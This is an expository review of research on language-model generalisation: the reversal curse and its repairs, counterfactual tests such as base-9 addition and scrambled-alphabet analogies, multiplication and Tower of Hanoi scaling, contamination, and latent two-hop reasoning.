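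On the invented celebrities, a 7-billion-parameter model's score at naming a person from the description after name-first training rose from 0% to 89.7% with names kept intact and to 99.0% with random segments. Producing a description from a name was harder, and only random segments helped much, raising the score from 4% to 70%. The improvement was much smaller for real celebrities. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models and asked them to name a celebrity when given one of the celebrity's parents. With the same computing power, first-try accuracy rose from 0.9% to 3.6%. Models this small know little about celebrities in either direction.

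Reverse training gives the model the fact in the order that the test requires, because the backward text puts the mother before the son. The model still has to transfer the fact from scrambled to normal English, and it does this well. But it has not learned to infer the reverse of a fact it has seen in only one order.

### A repair that withholds it

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, add sentences to the training data that contain no new information. For the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, they add "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". No training example puts Bob before Alice, so the researchers did withhold the reverse fact.

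They prove that this can work in a model with a single layer and fixed attention. In a simplified version with one couple, the model stores a small table of how strongly each name in a question supports each name as the answer, ignoring the rest of the wording. The fact sets the Alice-to-Bob entry to 1, and the bridge sentences set the Alice-to-Alice and Bob-to-Bob entries to 1. The training data doesn't determine the remaining Bob-to-Alice entry, x, which is needed to answer the reverse question.

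Among all the tables that fit the data, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm. This is the sum of the table's singular values, and it is low when the rows repeat one pattern. For x between 0 and 1,

norm without the bridge = 1 + x

norm with the bridge = √(5 − 2x + x²)

The first is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about getting from Bob to Alice. The second is smallest at x = 1, where both rows are the same. With the bridge, the simplest table that fits the data therefore also includes the reverse fact.

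Real models match the theory only partly. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 couples with randomly paired names, and adding the bridge raised the share of reverse questions it answered from zero to about 50%. The bridge's wording mattered, since the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" produced no reversal. The model also tended to copy the name from the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy fell with name length, from nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers to only 10% when they were three tokens long.

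Guessing would get far fewer than half of the 100 couples right, so an ordinary model can infer a reverse fact it has never read. But every couple in the experiment had its own bridge sentences, so the results do not show that bridges for some couples would help a model reverse facts about others. The repair would have to generalize in this way to work on ordinary text.

### What masked training teaches

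Masked training hides some words in a sentence and has the model fill them in from the words on both sides. Several groups have reported that it closes the reversal gap. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what a model learns when the gap closes.

They compared two forms of it. The first is the classic masked language model, for which they mostly used BERT-Large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters. The second keeps ordinary next-word prediction but puts a copy of the sentence with gaps before the complete sentence. For this they mostly used Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They trained small models from scratch on the simplest test facts, which consisted of three symbols, such as A > B. The other test facts were nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the invented celebrities. The models saw many facts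 in both orders, but saw the test facts only forwards. The table gives the percentage of reverse questions answered correctly.

| Facts | Next-word training only | Masked language model | Next-word training with gapped copies | Masked training, first item never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three symbols | near 0 | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | near 0 | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | near 0 | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

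The methods ran on different models, so the table does not show which is better. (The paper describes all the facts as new to the models. The invented celebrities had been public for more than a year before Gemma 3 came out, but the score near zero after ordinary training suggests that this made no difference.)

The most important result is in the last column, where Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the training but never hid the first item of a fact, the A in "A > B", so the model never had to predict it. The score fell to 0% on all three sets. Reading the sentence from both sides was therefore not enough. The model also had to be trained to predict A from B, as a reverse question requires. Masked training does this without showing the model the reversed sentence.

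In a further test of this requirement, the researchers trained a masked model on forward facts but left B visible at every step. The model scored 0% when given A and asked for B, even though the training sentences used that same order.

Masked training doesn't fully solve the problem either. *DiffER* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order. The models sometimes treated "Harry" and "Potter" as unrelated pieces, which led to half-invented names. They also did much worse when a question they had trained on was reworded, such as from "Who is A's parent?" to "Whose child is A?"

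### One fact or two entries

A model that answers both the forward and the reverse question might have stored one fact that it can use in either direction, or two separate entries. To look for signs of either, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity for 20 facts at the point where the answer was due, once for each question. The two patterns might be expected to resemble each other if both questions drew on one stored fact, but they were far apart.

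Even if the patterns for a fact and its reverse are far apart, some regular step could still turn any fact into its reverse. To look for one, the researchers subtracted the pattern for each reverse fact from the pattern for the forward fact. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. In the model trained with gapped copies, the probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from a fact and an unrelated one. In the masked language model, the probe failed mainly when the two separate facts were about the same subject. The researchers take this as evidence that the models store a fact and its reverse as two entries.

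The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The models were small, and a linear probe can find only simple relationships, so it could miss a more complicated link between a fact and its reverse. The two measurements also disagree on a detail, since the distances suggest that the model trained with gapped copies groups its facts by subject more than the masked language model does, and the probe suggests the opposite. A more basic problem is that the researchers measured activity just before the model answered. The forward answer is B and the reverse answer is A, so the patterns would have to differ somewhat even if both answers came from the same store.

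A theoretical paper seems at first to support a single store. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, analyse a model with one layer, in which the support that the word B gives to the answer A is

support = attention paid to B × stored strength of the link from B to A

The strength of a stored link does not depend on where the words appear in the sentence. Training a model to fill the gap in "___ is B" strengthens the link from B to A, which the model can also use to complete "B is ___". This explains how practice on forward sentences can carry over to reversed ones. But the link from A to B is a different number in the same table, and training strengthens it separately. The theory is therefore compatible with a fact being stored as two entries, and with the drop to 0% when a model never has to predict A.

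A model may need only two entries to behave correctly, a reply that Coda-Forno and colleagues raise themselves. They gave the trained models false statements to complete, such as "glon are more dangerous than", where a model that had merely linked the two words would answer "femp". The models never did, though they gave the right word when the reversed sentence was true, as someone who understood the comparison would. Coda-Forno and colleagues call the question of whether the models do this with separate memories "an implementation debate".

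That reply seems right for a user who only asks questions, but the difference would show when a fact changes. Berglund and colleagues cite work in which researchers edited a fact in a model and found that the edit did not carry over to the other order. If a model has two entries for a fact, one for each order, correcting one could leave the old answer in the other. A tester could check this without looking inside the model by teaching it an invented fact in both orders, correcting the fact in one order, and then asking about it in the other.

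## Familiar tasks under changed rules: counterfactual tests

A model that has read a fact in both orders can pass the reversal test without being able to reverse facts, so researchers use invented people in the test. Skills raise a similar problem. A model that adds correctly may have a general method, or it may have seen so many sums that it knows the usual answers. Changing the numbers, as the Apple team did with word problems, leaves the familiar rules of arithmetic in place, so a counterfactual test keeps the task and changes one of its rules.

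Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tests of this kind in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They asked models to add in base 9 instead of base 10, to work out what a program does if lists start at position 1 instead of 0, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The new rules change the answers but not the reasoning needed to reach them, so a model with a general method should do about as well under either set of rules.

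### Adding in base 9

Base 9 has nine digits, 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 36 and 47 in base 10, you add 6 and 7 to get thirteen, write 3 and carry 1, then add 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. The answer is 83. In base 9, thirteen is one nine with four left over, so you write 4 and carry 1. The next column again gives 8, and the answer is 84. (Sums that need no carrying, such as 23 + 41, have the same answer in both bases, so they cannot show which rule a model used.)

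A model might fail because it missed the instruction and added in base 10. Wu and colleagues tested for this with what they call a counterfactual comprehension check, which describes the base in the same words but asks the easier question of which number comes next. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30, and a model that answers 29 has not understood the rule. The table shows GPT-4's percentage of correct answers on two-digit sums in five bases, and on the check.

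| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Told to think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, with 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

Even when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it scored about 60 points lower in base 9 than in base 10. It passed 90% of the questions checking whether it understood base 9, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of the gap. Misunderstanding may explain more of the errors made by weaker models. Claude 1.3 got 0.9% of the base 9 sums right, but it also failed more than half of the check questions.

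GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarely used. Familiarity seems to have mattered more than closeness to the usual rule. Other tests showed the same pattern. For example, GPT-4 did best on drop D among the altered guitar tunings, and many guitarists use drop D.

Wu and colleagues concluded that models rely partly on procedures tied to the usual rules, but did not claim that models only recite, since GPT-4 still got many of the altered tasks right. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues expected that people could adapt given enough time, but did not test people.

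### Practice with a published rule

These scores are from a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Base 9 has since become a worse test because the paper names the rule and prints the prompts, and its authors released the data. A model may also need little practice to improve. As the third row of the table shows, sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's base 9 score from 38.6% to 88.4% without any training.

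A developer could supply thousands of such examples using the method in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of how models acquire and retain new material. The study took 10,000 ordinary questions on arithmetic and linear equations, converted the questions and their solutions into base 9, and checked the converted answers by program. It was not an attempt to pass the 2023 test. The paper notes that the resulting accuracy measures performance on questions of this kind "rather than a general revision of arithmetic behavior in other settings".

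A model that now scores 98% in base 9 may therefore be able to follow any rule it is given, or it may have been trained on base 9 until that became another familiar task. In a milder case from the 2023 results, GPT-4 probably scored better in base 8 partly because its training data contained a lot of it, which is not evidence of flexibility.

No one seems to have published a re-run of the original sums on the leading reasoning models with base 10 for comparison. The closest study is *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which included the number-base problems among its 11 datasets. GPT-5 scored 82.7 on the final outcomes and o4-mini-high scored 80.9. These are F1 scores, which combine how much of the correct answer a model gives with how much of what it gives is correct. The researchers also turned each problem into a diagram of causes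 and effects and supplied parts of the solution in advance. These scores can't be compared with GPT-4's 38.6%, and they don't show whether a gap remains.

A model can answer correctly without adding in the new base. It could solve 36 + 47 in base 9 by converting to base 10 and back. The numbers become 33 and 43, their sum is 76, and 76 in base 9 is 84. This method is valid, and it arguably takes more understanding of place value than reciting practised base 9 sums. But it has more steps, so there are more chances to make a mistake.

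Wu and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in a test about melodies. A musician who needs the fourth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which makes the changed task harder than the original. They add that needing this extra step could itself be a sign of dependence on the usual key. That seems fair for a model, but musicians do it too, and few people would say those musicians don't know the tune.

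### Drawing a new rule each time

A tester can avoid a published rule by picking a new one at the time of the test. The simplest way is to change the number base. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 50 problems for each combination of base, operation and length. They were studying repeated attempts, but a program that writes such problems could just as easily use another base. However, digits and letters provide enough symbols for only a few dozen convenient bases, and a developer could prepare a model for all of them.

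Shuffling the digits gives many more rules. Suppose the ten digits count upwards in the order 3, 8, 0, 5, 9, 1, 7, 2, 6, 4, so that 3 means zero and 8 means one. Then 57 + 91 means 36 + 45. The total is 81, which is written as 68 in these digits. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and a program can draw a new one for every question.

No model will have been trained on every order, but a model could have been trained on the general method of translating, adding and translating back. Success on new orders would then show only that it can handle this type of change. To find out whether it can handle changed rules in general, a tester would need a control test with a different type of change, such as the lists that start at 1.

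Very odd rules also make a task harder for reasons that have nothing to do with flexibility. The sum above takes about eight small steps: four digits to look up, two columns to add, and two digits to translate back. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, its accuracy will be

0.98⁸ ≈ 85%

compared with 0.98² ≈ 96% for an ordinary two-column sum. That is an 11-point gap in a model that follows the new rule without any trouble. Even base 9 and base 11 are not exactly matched to base 10. Wu and colleagues note that base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

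One remedy is to write the same sums with ten arbitrary symbols, such as a star for zero and a triangle for one. The model has just as much to look up, but the symbols have no usual values to mislead it. If it does worse with shuffled digits than with the arbitrary symbols, the digits' usual values are probably interfering.

### False rules in competition mathematics

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained two Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on competition problems from MATH. They then tested the models on ordinary problems and on versions with a changed rule, which a language model invented separately for each problem. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on the ordinary problems and 41.2% on the changed ones, while the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite memorised rules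 instead of reasoning from the ones they are given.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the altered problems. It picked out the main rule in each original, invented a false replacement, rewrote the question to include it and wrote a new solution. Three PhD students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Faulty questions at that rate could account for only a small part of drops of 34 and 28 points. But neither criterion covered whether Gemini's own answers were right.

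The published examples also raise doubts about whether the problems are sound. One problem changes the rule for counting a number's divisors so that certain figures are added instead of multiplied. For 12, the new rule gives 3 + 2 = 5. The model answered 3 × 2 = 6, which is the number of divisors 12 actually has (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). Another problem defines average speed as time divided by distance. For a journey of 120 km in two hours, the expected answer is "1/60 km/h", although the new formula would give hours per kilometre.

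Base 9 is a consistent system in which 84 is the correct answer to 36 + 47. The invented rules, by contrast, conflict with facts and definitions that the rest of the problem leaves unchanged, so a model that answers 6 may have given the standard mathematics priority over the instruction. Ignoring an explicit instruction is still a failure that users would want to know about, but it differs from being unable to reason under a new rule. Chen and colleagues report no comprehension check that would help to distinguish the two.

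The ordinary scores may also be too high. The experiments with truncated questions found that Qwen2.5 models had memorised many MATH problems, and a memorised answer becomes wrong once the rule changes. Some of the drop could therefore come from contamination of the original problems. The study doesn't give the models' scores on the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so it can't show how that training affected the gap.

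### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The longest dispute over counterfactual tests concerns a type of puzzle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 puzzles like this and several other kinds of analogy. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained specifically to do so.

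Because the alphabet is so familiar, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put a scrambled one in the prompt. It begins x y l k w b f z t, so z follows f. GPT-3 did much worse with it than with the usual one, and they argued that the original claim might not hold.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version. They made 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved, along with some alphabets of symbols, and gave the puzzles to GPT models and about 260 people. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right and GPT-4 got 45.2%. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the models' scores fell sharply, even though the models had mostly passed a comprehension check that asked for the letter before or after a given one. On the hardest puzzles the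 gap was much smaller because people got only 26.0% right, while GPT-4 got 19.5%.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the obstacle was counting. Some of the scrambled-alphabet puzzles move a letter two places along. In Hodel and West's alphabet, for example, k w b f becomes k w b t. To solve these, a model must work out letters' positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models count badly. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people.

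They also ran two checks for contamination, because Hodel and West's puzzles were already public. GPT-4 with code did almost equally well on a second, newly scrambled alphabet. Without code, a version of GPT-4 trained before the puzzles appeared did about as badly as a later one. Both results are good evidence that the improvement did not come from leaked questions.

The evidence about counting is weaker, because code was not the only difference between the two conditions. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it had no code, but let it write out its reasoning at length when it did, which alone may have produced some of the gain. Lewis and Mitchell likewise tested no step-by-step prompts or reasoning models. GPT-4's results on ten puzzles that extended a sequence by a two-place step do favour the counting explanation, since it solved only the one in which it used code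 to measure the step. But counting is a less convincing reason for failing the one-place puzzles, because the models could usually name the next letter when Lewis and Mitchell asked for it.

GPT-4 with code did as well as people, but this was also a modest achievement, since it solved only 40 of 60 one-place puzzles and 30 of 60 two-place ones. Nearly half of its errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In one puzzle, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h, the only answer counted as correct, while swapping gives h a q r j.

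Whether a model that needs to run code has passed depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the model can see an analogy, it seems reasonable to let it look up positions with code, much as an examiner might allow a calculator. Lewis and Mitchell were testing whether the skill holds up on unfamiliar material, and for that purpose a model that fails without code has a weakness, whatever the cause.

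### The same alphabet in 2026

Some newer models score far higher. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models the test set that Webb and colleagues used, with 600 puzzles for each step size. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
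| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models now beat the 51.5% that people scored on the two-place puzzles in the earlier study. But the alphabet is the one Hodel and West printed in 2023, and these puzzles have been in a public repository since then. Long and colleagues acknowledge that results from a single alphabet do not show how the models would do with others.

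Publication evidently did not give every model the answers, since GLM-5.3 would then have scored higher. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the one-place puzzles at low reasoning effort, ten points below its score at high effort. A model reciting answers should gain little from reasoning longer. Both facts suggest that GPT-5.4 works the puzzles out, though it may have learned to do so by training on puzzles of this type.

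Results on the puzzles about repairing a faulty sequence are harder to interpret. In 2024, GPT-4 with code missed all ten two-place puzzles of this type, each time by following another valid rule. Two years later, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%, perhaps because they also followed other valid rules. GPT-5.4 scored at least 93%. It may be better at picking the rule the puzzle's author intended, or it may have trained on puzzles with this answer key.

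A new alphabet would not settle that, because the same program would produce the same intended rules. It would show whether success depends on the published order of letters, and it would be easy to make, since 26 letters have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders. Testing the old GPT-4 on the same new puzzles, with room to write out its reasoning, would also show how much of the improvement since 2024 came from letting models think before they answer.

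## Problems of adjustable size: multiplication, logic grids and puzzles

Besides giving a puzzle a new alphabet, a tester can make a familiar kind of problem longer. In a compositional test, each step is easy and the difficulty comes from the number of steps. For example, anyone patient who knows the times tables and how to carry can multiply two ten-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so no model can have memorised all the products. If models master that size, the tester can move on to eleven digits.

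### Small steps drawn as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied three tasks of this kind in *Faith and Fate*. The first was multiplication. The second was the logic grid, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and with which pet. The third was to pick numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum, without picking two neighbours. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. Dynamic programming solves this by working along the list and keeping track of the best totals so far.

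They drew each solution as a graph, with a point for every intermediate result and arrows showing which results it depends on. For 7 × 49, you multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write 3 and carry 6, then multiply 7 by 4 and add the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. The graph shows the length of the longest chain of steps and how many results the solver has to keep in mind at once.

GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. The other two tasks showed the same decline. To test whether too few training examples caused the failures, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, most of the possible problems up to a certain size. It became nearly perfect on new problems within that range but failed on larger ones. Including the written working in the training examples did not change this, and neither did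 training for much longer, including one run that cost $50,000.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models mostly match fragments of a calculation to fragments they saw in training, instead of learning a general procedure.

### How small errors add up

A fall in accuracy as problems grow does not prove this, because occasional slips would also cause one. As in the sums with shuffled digits, if one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right with probability p has an accuracy of pⁿ over n steps. With a 1% error rate per step, accuracy is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% for 10 steps and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% for 100.

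| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model with a perfectly general method would follow this pattern, as would a careful pupil. We should therefore not expect equal scores on small and large problems, and a gap is evidence against a general method only if it is wider than slips alone would produce.

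GPT-3's failure beyond its training range seems too abrupt to be explained by occasional slips. Suppose it got 99% of three-digit multiplications right. Each involves nine products of single digits, while a four-digit multiplication involves sixteen, so at the same error rate per product it should get about 98% of four-digit multiplications right. Reliance on familiar fragments is a plausible explanation for the collapse. The model may also have lost track of digit positions in numbers longer than those it had trained on.

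More direct evidence came from counting how often the fragments of each calculation appeared in the training data. Fragments from correctly solved problems appeared much more often than fragments from problems the model got wrong. But the fragments came from the model's own working, which contains wrong steps when the answer is wrong. The training examples contained only correct steps, so part of the difference would appear whatever method the model used.

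The working was also a poor guide to how the model reached its answers. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect it had memorised many of these products.

They also give a mathematical argument that long problems defeat this kind of model. Let ε be the chance of making a mistake at a step, and c the chance of getting back on track at a step after an earlier mistake. The chance s of being right after n steps then satisfies

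s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) × s(n − 1) + c × (1 − s(n − 1))

and on long problems it falls to at most c / (c + ε). With ε at 1% and c at 0.01%, the limit is about 1%. The argument assumes that c is tiny because it considers only lucky recoveries. Reasoning models can also check their work and correct it. If a model had a 9% chance of recovering at each step, the limit would be 90%.

Errors are not independent in practice either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation history, models made more mistakes on later words.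 The Qwen3 models did not have this problem with thinking on. Accuracy can therefore fall faster than pⁿ for reasons unrelated to fragments. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported tests of reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The models did well on small versions, but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero on larger ones. In the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need at least 255. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the sizes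 where accuracy collapsed, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which makes a steady accumulation of errors look like a collapse. A model that makes a mistake once in about 370 moves would solve the puzzle 84% of the time with six disks, 50% with eight and 6% with ten. But Claude's results don't fit a constant error rate. That would put the first mistake at about the same move for any large stack, whereas Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

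*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the test design had caused the failures. A full list of moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 330,000 tokens, while the models could write at most about 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one.

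Output limits cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models stopped listing moves early. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came early in the list, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They also ruled out random token choice as the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles at temperature 0 and 18.2% at its usual temperature. They removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

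Lawsen also objected, correctly, that the original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of the river-crossing puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable cases and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

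Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, re-ran both puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the output limit, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable river crossings, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution repeats the same steps. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when puzzles differ in how much searching they require.

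Larger sizes also protect against contamination less in the Tower of Hanoi than in multiplication. The standard puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks, and a short, widely published procedure solves it. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models did worse on river crossings than on the Tower of Hanoi because large examples of river crossings are rarer on the web. A tester could instead choose both the starting and target positions of the disks at random. Eight disks have 3⁸ = 6,561 legal positions.

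Nobody seems to have published a full re-run of the four puzzles on the leading models of 2026. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that with thinking off broke a rule at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, but this shows little about larger models.

### Training on the generator

A program that makes unlimited test questions can also make unlimited training questions. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 such programs for both purposes in *REASONING GYM*. The programs cover algebra, logic, graphs, games and other areas, with adjustable difficulty and automatic answer checking. *TRON* (2026) lists SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE as similar collections. Copies of test questions can also get into training data, as the ZebraLogic puzzles did for Olmo 3, but a developer with the generator can train on new questions of the same kind without copying any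 from the test.

To measure how far this training carries over, Stojanovski and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning on some types of puzzle and tested them on others. The table shows some of the results, as percentages. The last row is for Llama 3.2 3B, and the other rows are for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic puzzles | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
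| Algorithmic puzzles | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | Patterns in grids (ARC) | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Generated mathematics | GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Generated mathematics | MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| Generated mathematics | MATH (Llama) | 45.1 | 46.2 |

The gains in algebra and geometry are large and go beyond the puzzles used in training, so the generalization was not just shallow. Some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format, which the training also rewarded. Training did not help with grid patterns, and the gain on GSM8K was smaller than its standard error. The Qwen model's 9.7-point gain on MATH, compared with only 1.1 points for Llama, is hard to trust because other Qwen2.5 models had memorised much of that test and improved on it even with random rewards.

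Harder settings of the same generator can show that a model's skill is limited. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71.9 points lower on the code puzzles at hard settings than at easy ones, and 33.8 points lower on the graph puzzles. But a developer can train on the hard settings too, so the control test has to use a different kind of puzzle.

### Written steps, tools, or neither

Models can solve much longer problems when they write out the steps. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words models could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. With thinking on, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written steps, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. The lists were new, so the models could not have memorised the totals, though Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that training on this task could change the results.

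A model can also use a calculator or write code, as in Lawsen's test with 15 disks. Whether that counts depends on the claim being tested, as it did with the scrambled alphabets. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to test reasoning and because programs that solve these puzzles are probably in the training data.

The remaining possibility is that the model combines the steps internally, without writing them down. Researchers test this by asking two-hop questions, which require two facts, one leading to the other, and having the model answer immediately. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", for example, a model must first identify the spouse.

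Models can sometimes answer questions about real people without working through each step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

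Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts to avoid shortcuts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on made-up marriages and birthplaces, with each fact in a separate document, and on practice two-hop questions about some of the people. The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance on people who weren't in the practice questions.

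Models could combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also did better when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, they could sometimes name the real creator of a fictional person's favourite programming language. Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of these mixed questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine facts internally, but that their success depends heavily on how they learned the facts.

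### Two-hop results from 2026

Newer models do much better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote new questions that join unrelated facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year numbered 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Such combinations are unlikely to appear in training data, and always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, the same models scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

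Because the old and new models answered the same unpublished questions, this is good evidence of real improvement. The size of Gemini's lead is less certain. Its reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some answers may still have used hidden reasoning. The best scores also came from adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question, which raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. The numbers contain no useful information, but they allow the model more internal computation.

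Greenblatt also tried a question that the researcher Leo Gao posted on the forecasting site Manifold in January 2023. It asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 36% on new questions of the same form. Greenblatt suggests that this was luck or that the question is unusually easy, since the cube is simple. Publication might also have helped Gemini, but it did not help every model, as Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 were wrong in all 128 attempts. Whatever the cause, Gemini's score on this question overstates its ability.

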